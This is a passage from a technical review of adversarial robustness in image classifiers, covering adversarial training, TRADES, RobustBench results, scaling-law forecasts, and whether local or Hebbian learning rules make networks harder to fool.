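The attack has to start again each round, because weights that resist the last round's perturbations may have new weak points. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem justifies step 4: the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, with that perturbation held fixed. PGD finds a strong perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so in practice the justification is approximate.

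Earlier defences trained networks on perturbations from a single large gradient step. A network trained this way can learn to resist that one step but still fail against several smaller ones, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Most strong training methods therefore use about ten steps.

### TRADES: one term for accuracy, one for stability

Adversarial training in this form never looks at the clean photograph. TRADES, a loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, does:

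$$L\big(f(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. It penalises the network for changing its answer under attack, whether or not the answer was right. The setting β controls the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

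In a hypothetical example, two networks classify a photograph of a cat as either cat or dog. Network A's prediction is confident but easy to disturb, while network B's is uncertain but barely changes when the image is perturbed.

| Network | Probability of "cat", clean | Probability of "cat", attacked | TRADES loss, β = 1 | TRADES loss, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
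| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

With β = 1 the loss slightly favours A, and with β = 5 it strongly favours B. Raising β should therefore reduce clean accuracy and increase robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6, and their network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. But its robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.7%.

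On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The TRADES loss doesn't account for all of the difference. In a later study of overfitting, Rice, Wong and Kolter got 53.4% by stopping ordinary adversarial training early, on a somewhat larger network.

### How far the repair gets

The table gives accuracies on clean images and under AutoAttack, with perturbations kept within RobustBench's ℓ∞ limits. WideResNets are ResNets with more channels per layer, and Swin-L is a large vision transformer. The ImageNet figures come from RobustBench's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

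| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary WideResNet | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | RobustBench's top WideResNet | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues' vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | RobustBench's top Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |

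RobustBench's newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so its leaderboard understates what is possible. Wu and colleagues' network is more robust than the top RobustBench entry and more accurate on clean images than the undefended baseline. They report a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, but they compare their network with an older entry at 71.1%. Their gain over the current top entry is 1.3 points.

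The advance was much larger on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used AdvXL, a method for adversarially training very large models on very large datasets, to reach 71.0%, which beat the earlier record by 11.4 points.

### What more data and larger networks contributed

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from images that no camera took. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can turn out millions of new cats and trucks after learning from the CIFAR-10 photographs. RobustBench has four results for the same large WideResNet:

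| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Other parts of the training recipe also changed over those years. Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test that varied only the share of synthetic images, keeping the network and the length of training fixed. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own photographs, the network reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With only synthetic images, it reached 94.4% and 73.6%, and a mixture with 90% synthetic images did about as well. The extra data improved both numbers by about 17 points, so at least in this network, a shortage of data caused much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and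 robustness.

A larger network and longer training also helped. Using a larger transformer raised the result from 71.3% to 72.2%, and training the smaller one for three times as many passes through the data raised it to 72.5%. The 75.0% result needed both the larger network and five times the original number of passes.

AdvXL changed more things at once. Its largest model has a billion parameters and learned from over a billion web images, with captions in place of class labels. A fixed text encoder turned the captions into lists of numbers, which served as the training targets. To limit computation, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a trial on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images in the first stage cut the computation to about a quarter and lowered robust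 accuracy by 2.0 points. Because the model, the data and the supervision all changed together, the 11.4 points can't be attributed to any one of them. Training still sent the error back through the whole image network.

### A ceiling near 90%

To find out how far scale alone could go, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, derived scaling laws for adversarial training, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of data. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results with

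$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains when both are infinite. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The formulas indicated that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. A bigger run, with 300 million unique synthetic images, reached the 73.7% that leads RobustBench.

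Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 modern GPUs running for about 3,000 years. The record run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

An extrapolation over nine powers of ten deserves some suspicion, particularly since it rests on one family of networks and one training recipe. The researchers looked for independent evidence by testing people. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of these images, and the people then classified the clean versions. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images.

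Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The study judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognisable example of the labelled class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5% and the average person 96.5%.

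The study tested only three people, all from the research team, and the perturbations targeted the network. Perturbations designed to fool people might do more damage. The match between 90% and 90.5% may therefore be partly luck. The invalid images are harder to dismiss, and they affect any classifier. If a horse no longer looks like a horse, dividing the classifier into modules will not help.

The strong claim implies some kind of limit, but the test images seem to account for most of the last 10%. The gap between 75% and 90% is harder to interpret. According to these formulas, more computation would close it, but the amount needed is absurdly large. A different architecture might close it with less. Wu and colleagues' transformer is weak evidence for this, and it is also trained end to end.

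### What adversarial training changes inside the network

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer an explanation of why the repair works, with a proof for a two-layer network on artificial data. (The name refers to cleaning up the network's weights, and has nothing to do with front ends that clean the image.) They model an input as a sparse mixture:

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of M are perpendicular directions that represent basic visual elements, z lists how strongly each element is present, and ξ is noise. Most entries of z are zero, much as a photograph contains only a few of all possible shapes and textures. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z.

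Ordinary gradient descent learns useful features here, and the network classifies almost every clean example correctly. But each training step also adds a little of whatever correlates with the label on average, and this leaves a trace of nearly every direction in every neuron. Allen-Zhu and Li call the trace a dense mixture. The mixture has little effect on a normal input, which contains few directions, but an attacker can perturb the input along all the directions in the mixture at once.

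An invented example illustrates the sizes involved. Suppose there are 10,000 directions of length 1, and each input contains 25 of them with strengths of +0.2 or −0.2, so that the input also has length 1. The label is the sign of the sum of these strengths. Each neuron should respond to one direction and ignore any response smaller than 0.02, but training has also added 0.004 times the sum of all the directions to its weights.

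On a normal input, the mixture typically adds about 0.004 to a neuron's response, which the threshold removes. Now let the attacker move the input by 0.1, a tenth of its length, spread evenly over all the directions. Each direction changes by only 0.001, but the mixture sums the changes:

$$0.004 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 0.04$$

All 10,000 neurons pass their threshold at once and drown out the 25 real signals. Without the mixture, the change at each neuron would be 0.001, too small to pass the threshold.

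The thresholds matter as much as the clean weights. Even with no mixture, a linear model would add up 10,000 changes of 0.001 and get 10, twice the largest total that the real signals can reach. Allen-Zhu and Li prove more generally that no training method can make linear models, and some other simple models, robust on their data. This fits the observation that adversarial training works better with larger networks.

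Their main theorem shows that after ordinary training, robust accuracy against small perturbations is close to zero, even with unlimited data and a penalty on large weights. It also shows that then adversarially training the same network with a simple gradient attack removes the mixtures and gives nearly perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation of that size.

Real networks show some of the same pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training. For most neurons it was around 0.8 or more, whereas the similarity to the random starting weights was 0.2 or less. Ordinary training had apparently already found most of each useful feature. In their ResNet-34, the modest adjustment from adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while clean accuracy fell from over 80% to over 65%.

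This account explains more easily than the clusters of Li, Pan and colleagues why tiny perturbations work on photographs. In their theory a whole neuron becomes an average of a few features, whereas here a neuron is mostly right and the weakness comes from thousands of small leftovers, so each pixel needs to change very little. In both theories, ordinary training misses a robust solution even in a two-layer network, and changing what the network trains on is enough to fix this.

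### A robust eye for a language model

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, are a harder case because they join separately trained parts. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA. In LLaVA, a vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, a small projection layer converts these into a form the language model can use, and a language model with seven billion parameters writes the answer.

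They swapped in different vision encoders and trained the rest of the system around each one. Then they attacked the images with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, using gradients through the whole system to push its output away from several correct answers. They scored two captioning tasks with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, and four question-answering tasks by accuracy, using 500 images from each dataset. In the table, "later adversarial training" means that attacked images were also used when training the system to follow instructions.

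| Vision encoder | Later adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | no | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | yes | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE | no | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only | no | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL, trained on images and captions | no | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
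| AdvXL, trained on images and captions | yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE is a version of CLIP trained to be more robust while keeping its outputs close to the original's, so that it fits existing systems. This constraint seems to leave it much less robust than it could be. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images with captions is the critical factor. The comparison with the ImageNet-only encoder supports this less firmly than they suggest, because that encoder is also smaller and was trained on far fewer images.

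Surprisingly, adversarial training on top of ordinary CLIP (second row) made the system worse at everything and left it with no robustness. Malik and colleagues describe their method as end-to-end, but by default the encoder's weights stay fixed at this stage, and only the projection layer and the language model learn. These later parts had to work with features that the attack had already distorted.

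Letting the gradient into the robust encoder lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although performance on clean images rose slightly. The system was more robust when the error signal took a shorter path, which supports training parts separately, but only to a limited extent. The encoder had become robust through adversarial training on web-scale data, with a gradient through all of its own layers, and the brief later stage probably overwrote some of what it had learned. The result is a reason to protect a good robust component, but it leaves open whether separate training could have produced that component more easily.

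### Lost accuracy, computing cost and unfamiliar attacks

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images, and research papers seldom state how many more. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where a published accuracy existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate by these amounts on average:

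| Test | Models compared | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes and fewer photographs of each. These averages include many old models, so they exaggerate the loss of accuracy with the newest methods. They may also understate the loss, because many of the robust models were trained on millions of extra images, which might also have improved an ordinary network. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, still 3.7 percentage points above Wu and colleagues' 95.8%.

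One way to recover accuracy is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS does this and scores 95.2% on clean images and 69.7% under attack on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is about two points higher than that of the best single WideResNets, but its accuracy under attack is a few points below the leader's.

Adversarial training requires much more computation than standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training iteration by nine, and Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole process. Faster methods that use weaker attacks tend to suffer from catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and gave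 a ResNet-18 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method that required several times as much computation did better in the comparison.

Adversarial training trains a network to resist one type of perturbation up to a set size, but attackers can use other types or larger perturbations that the training didn't include. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a benchmark by Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

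Training against one ℓp limit is giving networks more robustness under other ℓp limits. AdvXL trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, yet it beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and 13 points under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Architecture also matters. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first layer of their networks, which cuts the image into patches, with a short series of convolutions, layers that slide small filters over the image. This replacement and changes to the training recipe together improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, with even larger gains against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which the networks had not trained on. Against blur and fog, however, adversarial training helps on some datasets and hurts on others.

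### Losses that only looked robust

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it runs an attack during training, so many researchers have tried to get the same robustness from a better loss alone. A popular idea is to make the network's hidden features more clearly grouped, for example by pulling the features of all cats together and pushing them away from those of dogs. An attacker would then have to move an image's features a long way to change the label.

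RobustBench includes a defence against adversarial attack that restricts the network's hidden space. It classifies 89.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.28% under AutoAttack. ClusTR, a defence that encourages features to form clusters, classifies 91.0% of clean images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack. For a third defence, which regularises the network's gradients with respect to the image, the figures are 93.8% and 0.26%.

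The flaw in the first two is that the loss does not ensure that a small change to the pixels causes only a small change to the features. Without that, a wide gap between the features of cats and dogs does not help. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated with adaptive attacks had the same weakness. It replaced cross-entropy with a loss that draws each class towards a fixed centre, which gave the standard attack a poor objective. An attack that aimed directly at the centres of other classes removed nearly all the apparent robustness.

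Smaller overestimates of robustness remain near the top of the RobustBench rankings, where the standard attack, AutoAttack, is not always strong enough to reveal them. RobustBench therefore invites adaptive attacks and records the lowest accuracy found. MeanSparse modifies the leading WideResNet after training by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in its features. Under AutoAttack, the modified network had a robust accuracy of 75.3%, an apparent gain of 1.6 points over the original's 73.7%. An attack that approximated the gradient of the new operation reduced this to 73.1%, slightly below the original. Another defence added a block based on differential equations to a network with 66.6% robust accuracy and seemed to raise it to 71.3%. Transferring perturbations computed on the original network helped to reduce that to 64.2%.

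TRADES also changes the loss, and networks trained with it do resist attack. Unlike the losses that failed, it has a maximum in its second term, which trains the network against a new attack in every round.

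## Are models trained without end-to-end gradients harder to fool?

If sending one gradient back through every layer makes networks fragile, models trained in other ways should be harder to fool. Shallow classifiers can test this because they have no hidden layers for a gradient to cross, and so can deep networks in which each layer has its own training objective. Adversarial training can't, because the gradient still passes through every layer.

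### Shallow models are easy to fool

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Training finds that boundary by solving a single optimisation problem, without passing errors back through layers. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked SVMs and small neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. In one task, the classifiers detected malicious PDF files by counting the keywords inside them. The attacker could only add keywords, because deleting some might have broken the malicious code, but the altered files still got past both SVMs and neural networks with high probability. The attack also worked when the attacker had to train a substitute classifier on a small sample of similar files.

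Depth does not seem to make models easier to fool. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used one gradient step to change every pixel of the MNIST digits by a quarter of the brightness range. A classifier with no hidden layers mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits, and a deeper network mislabelled 89.4%.

Their explanation is simple arithmetic. A linear classifier computes a score ⟨w, x⟩, and a perturbation δ changes it by ⟨w, δ⟩. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

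$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i), \qquad \langle w, \delta\rangle = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs has 3,072 weights, all of size 0.01, and an attacker can change each input value by up to the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.0314. The worst-case change moves the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The attack therefore moves the score about 55 (√3072) times as far as random noise of the same size. ImageNet networks usually take 150,528 input values per photograph, which raises the ratio to about 388.

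This explains why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under an attack that changes each pixel no more than the noise does. Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the score before the attack. If every pixel in an image differed from mid-grey by 0.25, in exactly the pattern of the weights' signs, the image would score 7.7, and a shift of 0.96 would hardly matter. Photographs match a classifier's weights far less closely than that.

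### Untrained networks are fragile as well

Random weights are an even cleaner control, because no training of any kind has shaped them. Draw the weights of a linear classifier at random with typical size s. The score of an image x is then typically about s‖x‖, while the weight vector has length about s√d, where d is the number of inputs. Dividing one by the other gives the distance from the image to the decision boundary:

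$$\frac{s\,\|x\|}{s\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}$$

For the mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, with a length of 27.7, this is 0.5, which happens to be RobustBench's ℓ2 limit.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proves that the same scaling holds for most inputs to random networks with several layers, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to a wide range of layer widths. These theorems give the order of magnitude but not the constant, so the match with 0.5 is partly luck. Still, they get the scale right, which the feature-averaging theorem did not.

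An untrained network has no useful accuracy to lose, so these theorems don't establish how fragile a trained one will be. They do suggest that a network is fragile before training begins and that training has to remove this fragility. A loss on clean photographs does little to penalize it. This fits the weak claim about end-to-end training much better than the strong one. End-to-end gradients may still add fragility of their own, but testing this requires deep networks trained another way.

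### The case for a loss at every layer

Duan and Príncipe give the main reason to expect local training to help. Engineers may want hidden layers to have particular properties, for robustness or other reasons. A penalty at the output acts on those layers through the non-linear layers in between, so its effect on them is hard to control. A loss attached directly to a hidden layer avoids this problem.

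The most successful methods in Duan and Príncipe's survey train and freeze one block at a time. Some train each block with a temporary classifier, while others train it to move the features of images with different labels further apart. Other methods keep some communication between blocks. In target propagation, an extra model works backwards from the correct answer to estimate what an earlier block should have produced. With synthetic gradients, an extra model predicts the gradient that later blocks would have sent back, so the block can be updated without waiting for it.

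Local training of this kind loses surprisingly little accuracy. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, without the shortcuts that ResNets have. A VGG with 11 layers, trained in blocks of three, classified 67.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 67.9% when trained end-to-end. A 19-layer version trained as two blocks got 70.8%, compared with 69.7% for end-to-end training.

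These accuracies were measured on clean images, and high clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness. ClusTR also rewarded well-separated features, but it failed completely under AutoAttack. A local loss gives engineers control over a layer, but they still have to choose an objective that favors robustness.

### Hebbian costs inside an end-to-end network

Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, also criticize end-to-end training for giving engineers no control over the features a network extracts. Ordinary networks produce many weak responses in each layer. Cekic and colleagues wanted a few strong ones, expecting that noise and small perturbations would then have less effect.

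They borrowed from Hebbian learning, an old idea in neuroscience that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. At each position in the image, a layer has N filters with responses y. Sort the responses from largest to smallest. The layer then tries to maximise

$$L_{\text{block}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y^{(k)} \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{k=K+1}^{N} y^{(k)}$$

The first term, the Hebbian part, strengthens the K most active filters. The second, which Cekic and colleagues call anti-Hebbian, weakens the rest. They set K to a tenth of the filters and λ to 0.1. For example, in a layer with ten filters, one response of 3.0 and nine of 0.5 would score 3.0 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.95. Ten equal responses of 0.75 would have the same total but score 0.675.

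Two changes to the architecture add to the competition. Divisive normalisation divides each response by a weighted mix of the average response at its position and the highest such average in the image. This lets strong filters suppress weak ones, and including the highest average stops the division from amplifying empty regions until they look important. A threshold then sets all but the top 20% of each filter's responses to zero.

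Cekic and colleagues made these changes in the first six blocks of a 16-layer VGG and trained it on CIFAR-10. They also removed one component at a time. The noise in the table has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Clean | Noise | ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Full Hebbian version | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
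| Without the Hebbian cost | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| Without divisive normalisation | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| Without the threshold | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

The gain is large under noise but small under attack, and the attacks were mild, with an ℓ∞ limit a quarter of RobustBench's and an ℓ2 limit half of RobustBench's. An adversarially trained VGG is a fairer comparison than the undefended one. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, trained one that kept 42.5% accuracy under PGD at RobustBench's full ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, with 79.9% on clean images. Clean accuracy isn't matched in either comparison, so it is hard to say what the Hebbian version gives up for its robustness.

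The ablations show that the local Hebbian cost helps only in combination with the right architecture. The network did slightly worse under attack than a standard VGG when it had the new architecture but no Hebbian cost, and much worse when it had the cost but no threshold. A comparison that changed both the cost and the architecture at once could not have separated their effects.

Cekic and colleagues used AutoAttack as well as gradient attacks, and found that gradient-free attacks did no extra damage, which is decent evidence against gradient masking. There is more doubt about the threshold, because they do not describe an attack designed to target it, and AutoAttack has already shown the weakness of another defence that kept only its largest responses.

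The network is also still trained end to end. The full loss is the cross-entropy minus a weighted sum of the layers' Hebbian costs, and the gradient of the cross-entropy travels back to the first layer. Bakiskan (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, reports that when the gradients of the Hebbian costs travelled back too, the early layers adjusted so that the same few filters were highly active for almost every image. This satisfied the costs, while the remaining filters did the classification. Blocking those gradients at each layer's input, along with normalising the weights, prevented the problem. This network therefore had a good reason to keep an error signal local, although the thesis does not measure how much robustness the blocking adds.

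Bakiskan also tested the network on common corruptions of CIFAR-10, where it looks better. Its average accuracy was 67.7%, against 63.1% for an adversarially trained VGG and 53.0% for a standard one. Most of its lead over the adversarially trained network came from a few corruptions. It scored 76.3% against 18.0% under reduced contrast, and 63.3% against 29.7% in fog. Divisive normalisation probably explains much of the contrast result, since it cancels any overall scaling of a layer's input. The adversarially trained network was still more accurate on noise.

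### SoftHebb learns its features without labels

SoftHebb goes further and removes the error signal from the hidden layer altogether. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, trained one layer of 2,000 neurons without labels. Each neuron computes u, the similarity between its weights and the image. A softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, converts these similarities into shares y that add up to 1. The weight from pixel i to neuron k then changes by

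$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\, y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik})$$

where η sets the step size. A neuron with a large share moves its weights towards the image, and the subtracted term keeps the weights from growing without limit. Moraitis and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the data, the weights settle when each neuron points at the average of one natural group of images, such as sevens written in a certain style. Only afterwards does a linear classifier learn from labels which neurons go with which digit.

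In the cluster theory, the decoupled network was more robust than the averaged one. SoftHebb resembles the decoupled network, so there is a theoretical reason to hope that it would be robust too.

On clean MNIST digits, SoftHebb reached 97.8%, and a network of the same size trained with backpropagation reached 98.65%. Under PGD, the backpropagation network fell to about 50% when each pixel could change by 16/255. SoftHebb fell that far only at about 64/255, where the backpropagation network was at zero. The perturbations also looked different, because to make SoftHebb classify a 4 as a 0, the attack had to produce an image that people would also call a 0. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs, though the gap in clean accuracy was wider (87.5% against 90.6%).

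The two networks differ in more than the gradient, and Moraitis and colleagues controlled for some of the other differences. K-means and principal component analysis, two older methods that also learn without labels, were less robust than SoftHebb, so the lack of labels can't be the whole explanation. K-means was less robust even though its clean accuracy was almost the same (90.6% against 91.1%, with 100 neurons each). Putting a softmax in the hidden layer of the ordinary network didn't reproduce SoftHebb's robustness.

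The attack is the weaker part of the evidence. Moraitis and colleagues tuned PGD carefully, with 200 steps and five random starts, but they report no other attack. A competitive softmax can flatten gradients, which can make PGD fail even on a model that is easy to fool. An attack without gradients would have been an easy way to check for this. However, the perturbations that turn a 4 into a recognisable 0 suggest that PGD had useful gradients to follow.

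The baseline was also undefended. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept about 89% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.3, or roughly 77/255, where SoftHebb would be below 50%. MNIST is also unusually easy to defend, because nearly every pixel is black or white, so rounding removes most small changes.

On CIFAR-10, the same single layer reached only about 50% accuracy on clean photographs. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, therefore stacked several SoftHebb layers, training and freezing each before starting the next. With three hidden layers, accuracy rose to 80.3%, compared with 84.0% for the same architecture trained with backpropagation. With five, accuracy was 27.3% on ImageNet, about 49 points below an ordinary ResNet-50. Journé and colleagues mention sensitivity to attack as a drawback of training on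 a global loss, but their main experiments measure only clean accuracy. These experiments leave open the main question of whether SoftHebb's robustness on digits extends to photographs.

### Learning rules that imitate backpropagation

Other rules avoid backpropagation but aim for a similar result. In equilibrium propagation, the activity of a network with connections in both directions first settles. The algorithm then nudges the output slightly towards the correct label and lets the activity settle again. Each weight changes according to how the activity of the two units it connects differs between the two settled states. Every update is local, but the nudge at the output reaches the first layer through the network's activity, and for a very small nudge the update matches the gradient of the final loss. Predictive coding also approximates backpropagation by letting activity settle. Feedback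 alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights.

In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) report that these models were about as robust as adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training or a loss of clean accuracy. They tested both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Their findings contradict Moraitis and colleagues, who presumed that approximations of backpropagation would share its weakness to attack.

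That is the most favourable result for any of these rules, but it may overstate the models' robustness. They settle into an answer through many repeated steps, much like the models with optimisation loops that RobustBench excludes because standard attacks are unreliable on them. Mansingh and colleagues expected the feedback connections to provide the robustness. If they are right, the robustness comes from the architecture, and training the same network with ordinary backpropagation should give much the same result.

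In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, Akrout (2019) reported that MNIST networks trained with feedback alignment had 98% accuracy under attack, against 0.03% for those trained with backpropagation. The gap narrowed on CIFAR-10. A weak attack tends to produce this kind of near-immunity in networks with no defence. An attacker can use backpropagation to compute a trained network's exact gradients, however the network learned its weights.

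Low clean accuracy complicates all such comparisons. Journé and colleagues collected published CIFAR-10 results for networks of four to six layers. Predictive coding had reached about 60% accuracy, feedback alignment 71.8% and equilibrium propagation 78.5%. A classifier that ignores fine detail may be both less accurate and harder to fool, and an ordinary network limited to the same clean accuracy might also be harder to fool.

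### Replacing layers one group at a time

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, kept backpropagation and tested which layers make a network fragile. They divided VGGs and ResNets into six modules each, trained the networks either normally or adversarially, then reset some of the layers and retrained them the other way while the rest stayed frozen. On CIFAR-10, retraining the first two modules normally was enough to remove an adversarially trained network's robustness, with little effect on clean accuracy. Retraining only the late modules adversarially did not make a normal network robust.

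The pattern was weaker on larger images. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered a good deal. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that this is partly because objects fill more of the image and most of the network's weights are in later layers.

They also examined the layers' outputs. After the first block, attacked images already gave features unlike those of normal images, and after the fourth the two groups hardly overlapped. An attacked photograph of a dog therefore produces combinations of features that are new to the later layers, rather than simply the features of a cat.

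One of Siddiqui and Breuel's results seems to favour the strong claim. When they reset early layers of a normally trained network to random values, without retraining, accuracy under attack tended to rise. They take this as a sign that training creates the weakness. But resetting layers usually severely reduced clean accuracy, and a damaged network can easily gain accuracy under attack. For example, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 photograph "cat" scores 10% under any attack, compared with 0% for a normal network.

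### The order of training matters as much as the layer

Bakiskan and colleagues ran similar experiments one layer at a time, and their results complicate the idea that the weakness is in the early layers. Their ResNet has 17 main convolutional layers. When every layer was trained adversarially, its accuracy was 84.0% on clean images and 48.4% under PGD at 8/255. They then trained the whole network either normally or adversarially, froze one part, reset the rest and trained it with the other method. The table shows the results.

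| Split after layer | Early part | Late part | Part trained last | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | adversarial | early | 85.6% | 13.4% |
| 1 | normal | adversarial | late | 84.4% | 47.6% |
| 5 | normal | adversarial | early | 89.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | normal | adversarial | late | 83.0% | 43.1% |
| 9 | normal | adversarial | late | 72.5% | 17.5% |
| 13 | adversarial | normal | early | 78.6% | 45.8% |
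| 13 | adversarial | normal | late | 86.2% | 29.3% |

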